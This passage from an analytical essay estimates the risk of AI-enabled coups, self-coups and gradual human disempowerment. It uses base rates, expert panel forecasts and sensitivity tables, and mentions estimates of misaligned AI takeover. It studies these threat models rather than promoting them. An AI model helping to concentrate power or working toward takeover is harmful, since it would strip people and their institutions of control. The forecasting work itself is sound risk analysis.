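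Multiplying the chances of the two uncertain steps gives 16%, so a total of 10% requires about a 60% chance that the other conditions hold. If each uncertain step had a 20% chance, the total would be 2.5%, and at 60% each it would be 22.5%. Davidson also wondered whether his answer was too low, because a company leader and a president are separate routes to a seizure of power. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one seizure would be 19%. The estimate is an inside view that uses no base rate, so its precision depends entirely on how well someone can judge the individual steps.

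The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia already are. The median expert expected little change overall. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that the total would reach five or more.

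We can work out roughly what this implies for one country. If each of the eight has the same independent chance *p* of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least two do is

1 − (1 − *p*)^8 − 8*p*(1 − *p*)^7

This equals 25% when *p* is about 12%. The same *p* gives a 6% chance of three or more, close to the panel's 5%, so the two answers are consistent. But the countries share technologies and political movements, so several might fall together. If they did, the average risk per country could be as low as 7%.

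These forecasts cover any route to authoritarian rule, including ones in which AI plays little part. They start from the present state of democracy, on which the main indexes disagree. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes full democracies as "extremely stable" and reports that democracy is stabilizing worldwide, with the United States as the glaring exception. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"* (2026), which summarizes V-Dem's findings, reports that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. Six of the ten new cases were in Europe and North America. Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) also lists a forecast of 7.08 for the American score on the Democracy Index in 2040, well above the authoritarian range, which ends at 4. That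 forecast shows what people consider most likely, and it is compatible with a small chance of a much lower score.

Some critics accept that a coup is possible but doubt that AI will concentrate power enough. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI's abilities may level off, or that AI may contribute too little to its own development to give one company a lasting lead. Governments, voters and the press also have strong reasons to resist anyone who tries to take their power. Davidson and colleagues themselves think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels, so any forecast depends on whether people adopt them.

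Warnings may change the risk too. If leaders believe a rival is about to seize power, they might try to seize it first. Publicity could also give others the idea. A historical base rate can't reflect this effect, because few earlier plotters acted on a forecast about a new technology.

In a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that a takeover by people could lower the risk of a takeover by AI, because it might end the race to build more powerful systems. One of the report's authors partly agreed. Davidson's rough estimate for AI takeover is also 10%, but the two risks can't be combined as if they were independent, since either event could prevent the other.

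### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a collapse of human influence that could happen without a coup, a sudden jump in capability or a plan to take over. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending.

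If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change. The economy might boom, and people might even grow richer, while they lose any real say in what it produces.

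A dataset of instability onsets would probably miss gradual institutional decline. A country that lost one Polity point a year would go from 10 to 0 in a decade without losing the six points in three years that usually mark an adverse regime change. The score might not fall at all if elections continued but governments depended on AI for advice, revenue and administration.

Lists of incumbent takeovers are a closer class because they include slow changes. The match is still poor, since the lists only count cases in which a leader removes a check on power, and in this scenario there may be no such person. *AI-enabled coups* suggests another comparison, with countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue. Their governments often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. Researchers can measure where a government's revenue comes from, so this class has data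 that the others lack. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a shift to resource revenue. But oil states still need people to run them, and a highly automated state might not.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance, so that every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organize, fight over AI and sometimes reverse its spread, and thinks that merely expecting superhuman AI could cause a sudden social upheaval. The history of the British monarchy supports part of this objection. Kings and queens lost nearly all their power over several centuries while keeping their titles, which looks like gradual disempowerment. But the process included the execution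 of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688, and any list of onsets would have included both. A slow loss of control may therefore produce some dateable events, even if they don't mark when the loss began or ended.

Davidson is skeptical for a different reason. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to AI that shared human goals could be a good outcome. Combining this guess with his 10% estimate for an American coup gives about a 1% chance of gradual disempowerment, though he was not answering exactly the same question in both places.

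A co-author of the disempowerment paper replied to a similar criticism in the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, those representatives might fail to solve collective problems. In an arms race, for example, the co-author was unsure whether more sophisticated diplomats would find a settlement or invent new kinds of threat and commitment that make one impossible. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether groups cooperate better as all their members become more intelligent, which no dataset of coups or collapses can show.

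### One forecast under three classes

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that one person or a small group escapes the checks on power in an established democracy within ten years. The counts in this example are illustrative. For coups and self-coups, the class is again 2,000 country-years of established democracy, with no coup attempts and two failed self-coup attempts, at the US Capitol and in South Korea. For gradual takeovers, the class is 40 rich democracies observed for 30 years each, with three cases, in Turkey, Hungary and Poland.

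Laplace's rule turns these counts into yearly rates:

- **Coups:** 1 / 2,002, or 0.05% a year for attempts. If half succeed, the rate of successful coups is 0.025%.
- **Self-coups:** 3 / 2,002, or 0.15% a year for attempts. With no successes in two attempts, the rule gives a 25% chance of success, so the rate is 0.037%.
- **Gradual takeovers:** 4 / 1,202, or 0.33% a year. The count includes only takeovers that went far enough to end democracy by at least one measure, so there is no separate chance of success.

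The next step is to adjust for AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI removes the need for human cooperation from the start of the decade. If it does, attempts become ten times as common, and 90% of coups and self-coups succeed. For gradual takeovers, the whole rate rises tenfold. Weighting the old and new conditions by 70% and 30% gives:

| Class | Ten-year chance, old conditions | Ten-year chance, if AI replaces cooperation | Combined |
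|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | 0.25% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Self-coups | 0.4% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Gradual takeovers | 3.3% | 29% | 11% |

Gradual takeovers give the highest estimate both before and after the adjustment. That estimate also depends most on definitions. Voters later removed the governments of Hungary and Poland, and a forecaster who therefore excludes them and counts only Turkey would start from 1.7% instead of 3.3%. The three classes overlap, so a forecaster should not simply add the combined figures. None of the classes covers a seizure by a company, which would need its own estimate.

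To see which assumption matters most, we can take the self-coup forecast of 4.1% and change one input at a time:

| Assumption | Range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in attempts if AI replaces cooperation | none to 30 times | 0.7% to 10% |
| Reference class | coups to gradual takeovers | 1.5% to 11% |
| Chance that AI replaces cooperation | 10% to 60% | 1.6% to 7.8% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds with AI | 50% to 100% | 2.4% to 4.5% |

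Varying the assumed increase in attempts changes the estimate by a factor of about 15. The choice of reference class changes it by a factor of seven, the chance that AI replaces cooperation by five, and the chance of success by two. The ranges are judgments, but the range for attempts has to be wide because nobody has observed how often leaders would try to seize power if they did not need anyone's help.

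The forecasts also depend on when AI replaces human cooperation. If this happened only halfway through the decade, the self-coup figure would fall from 13% to about 7%, and the combined forecast from 4.1% to 2.3%. Slow adoption by armies and governments would therefore lower a ten-year forecast substantially, but would lower a forecast for the whole century much less.

As a rough check, the expert panel's 12% chance by 2040, if AI progress is rapid, is equivalent to about 9% over ten years. That lies between the 4.4% for coups and the 13% for self-coups in the AI column, so a tenfold increase in attempts seems close to what the experts expect. But rapid progress does not guarantee that AI will replace soldiers and officials. If it probably won't, the panel's answer implies a larger increase in the cases where it does.
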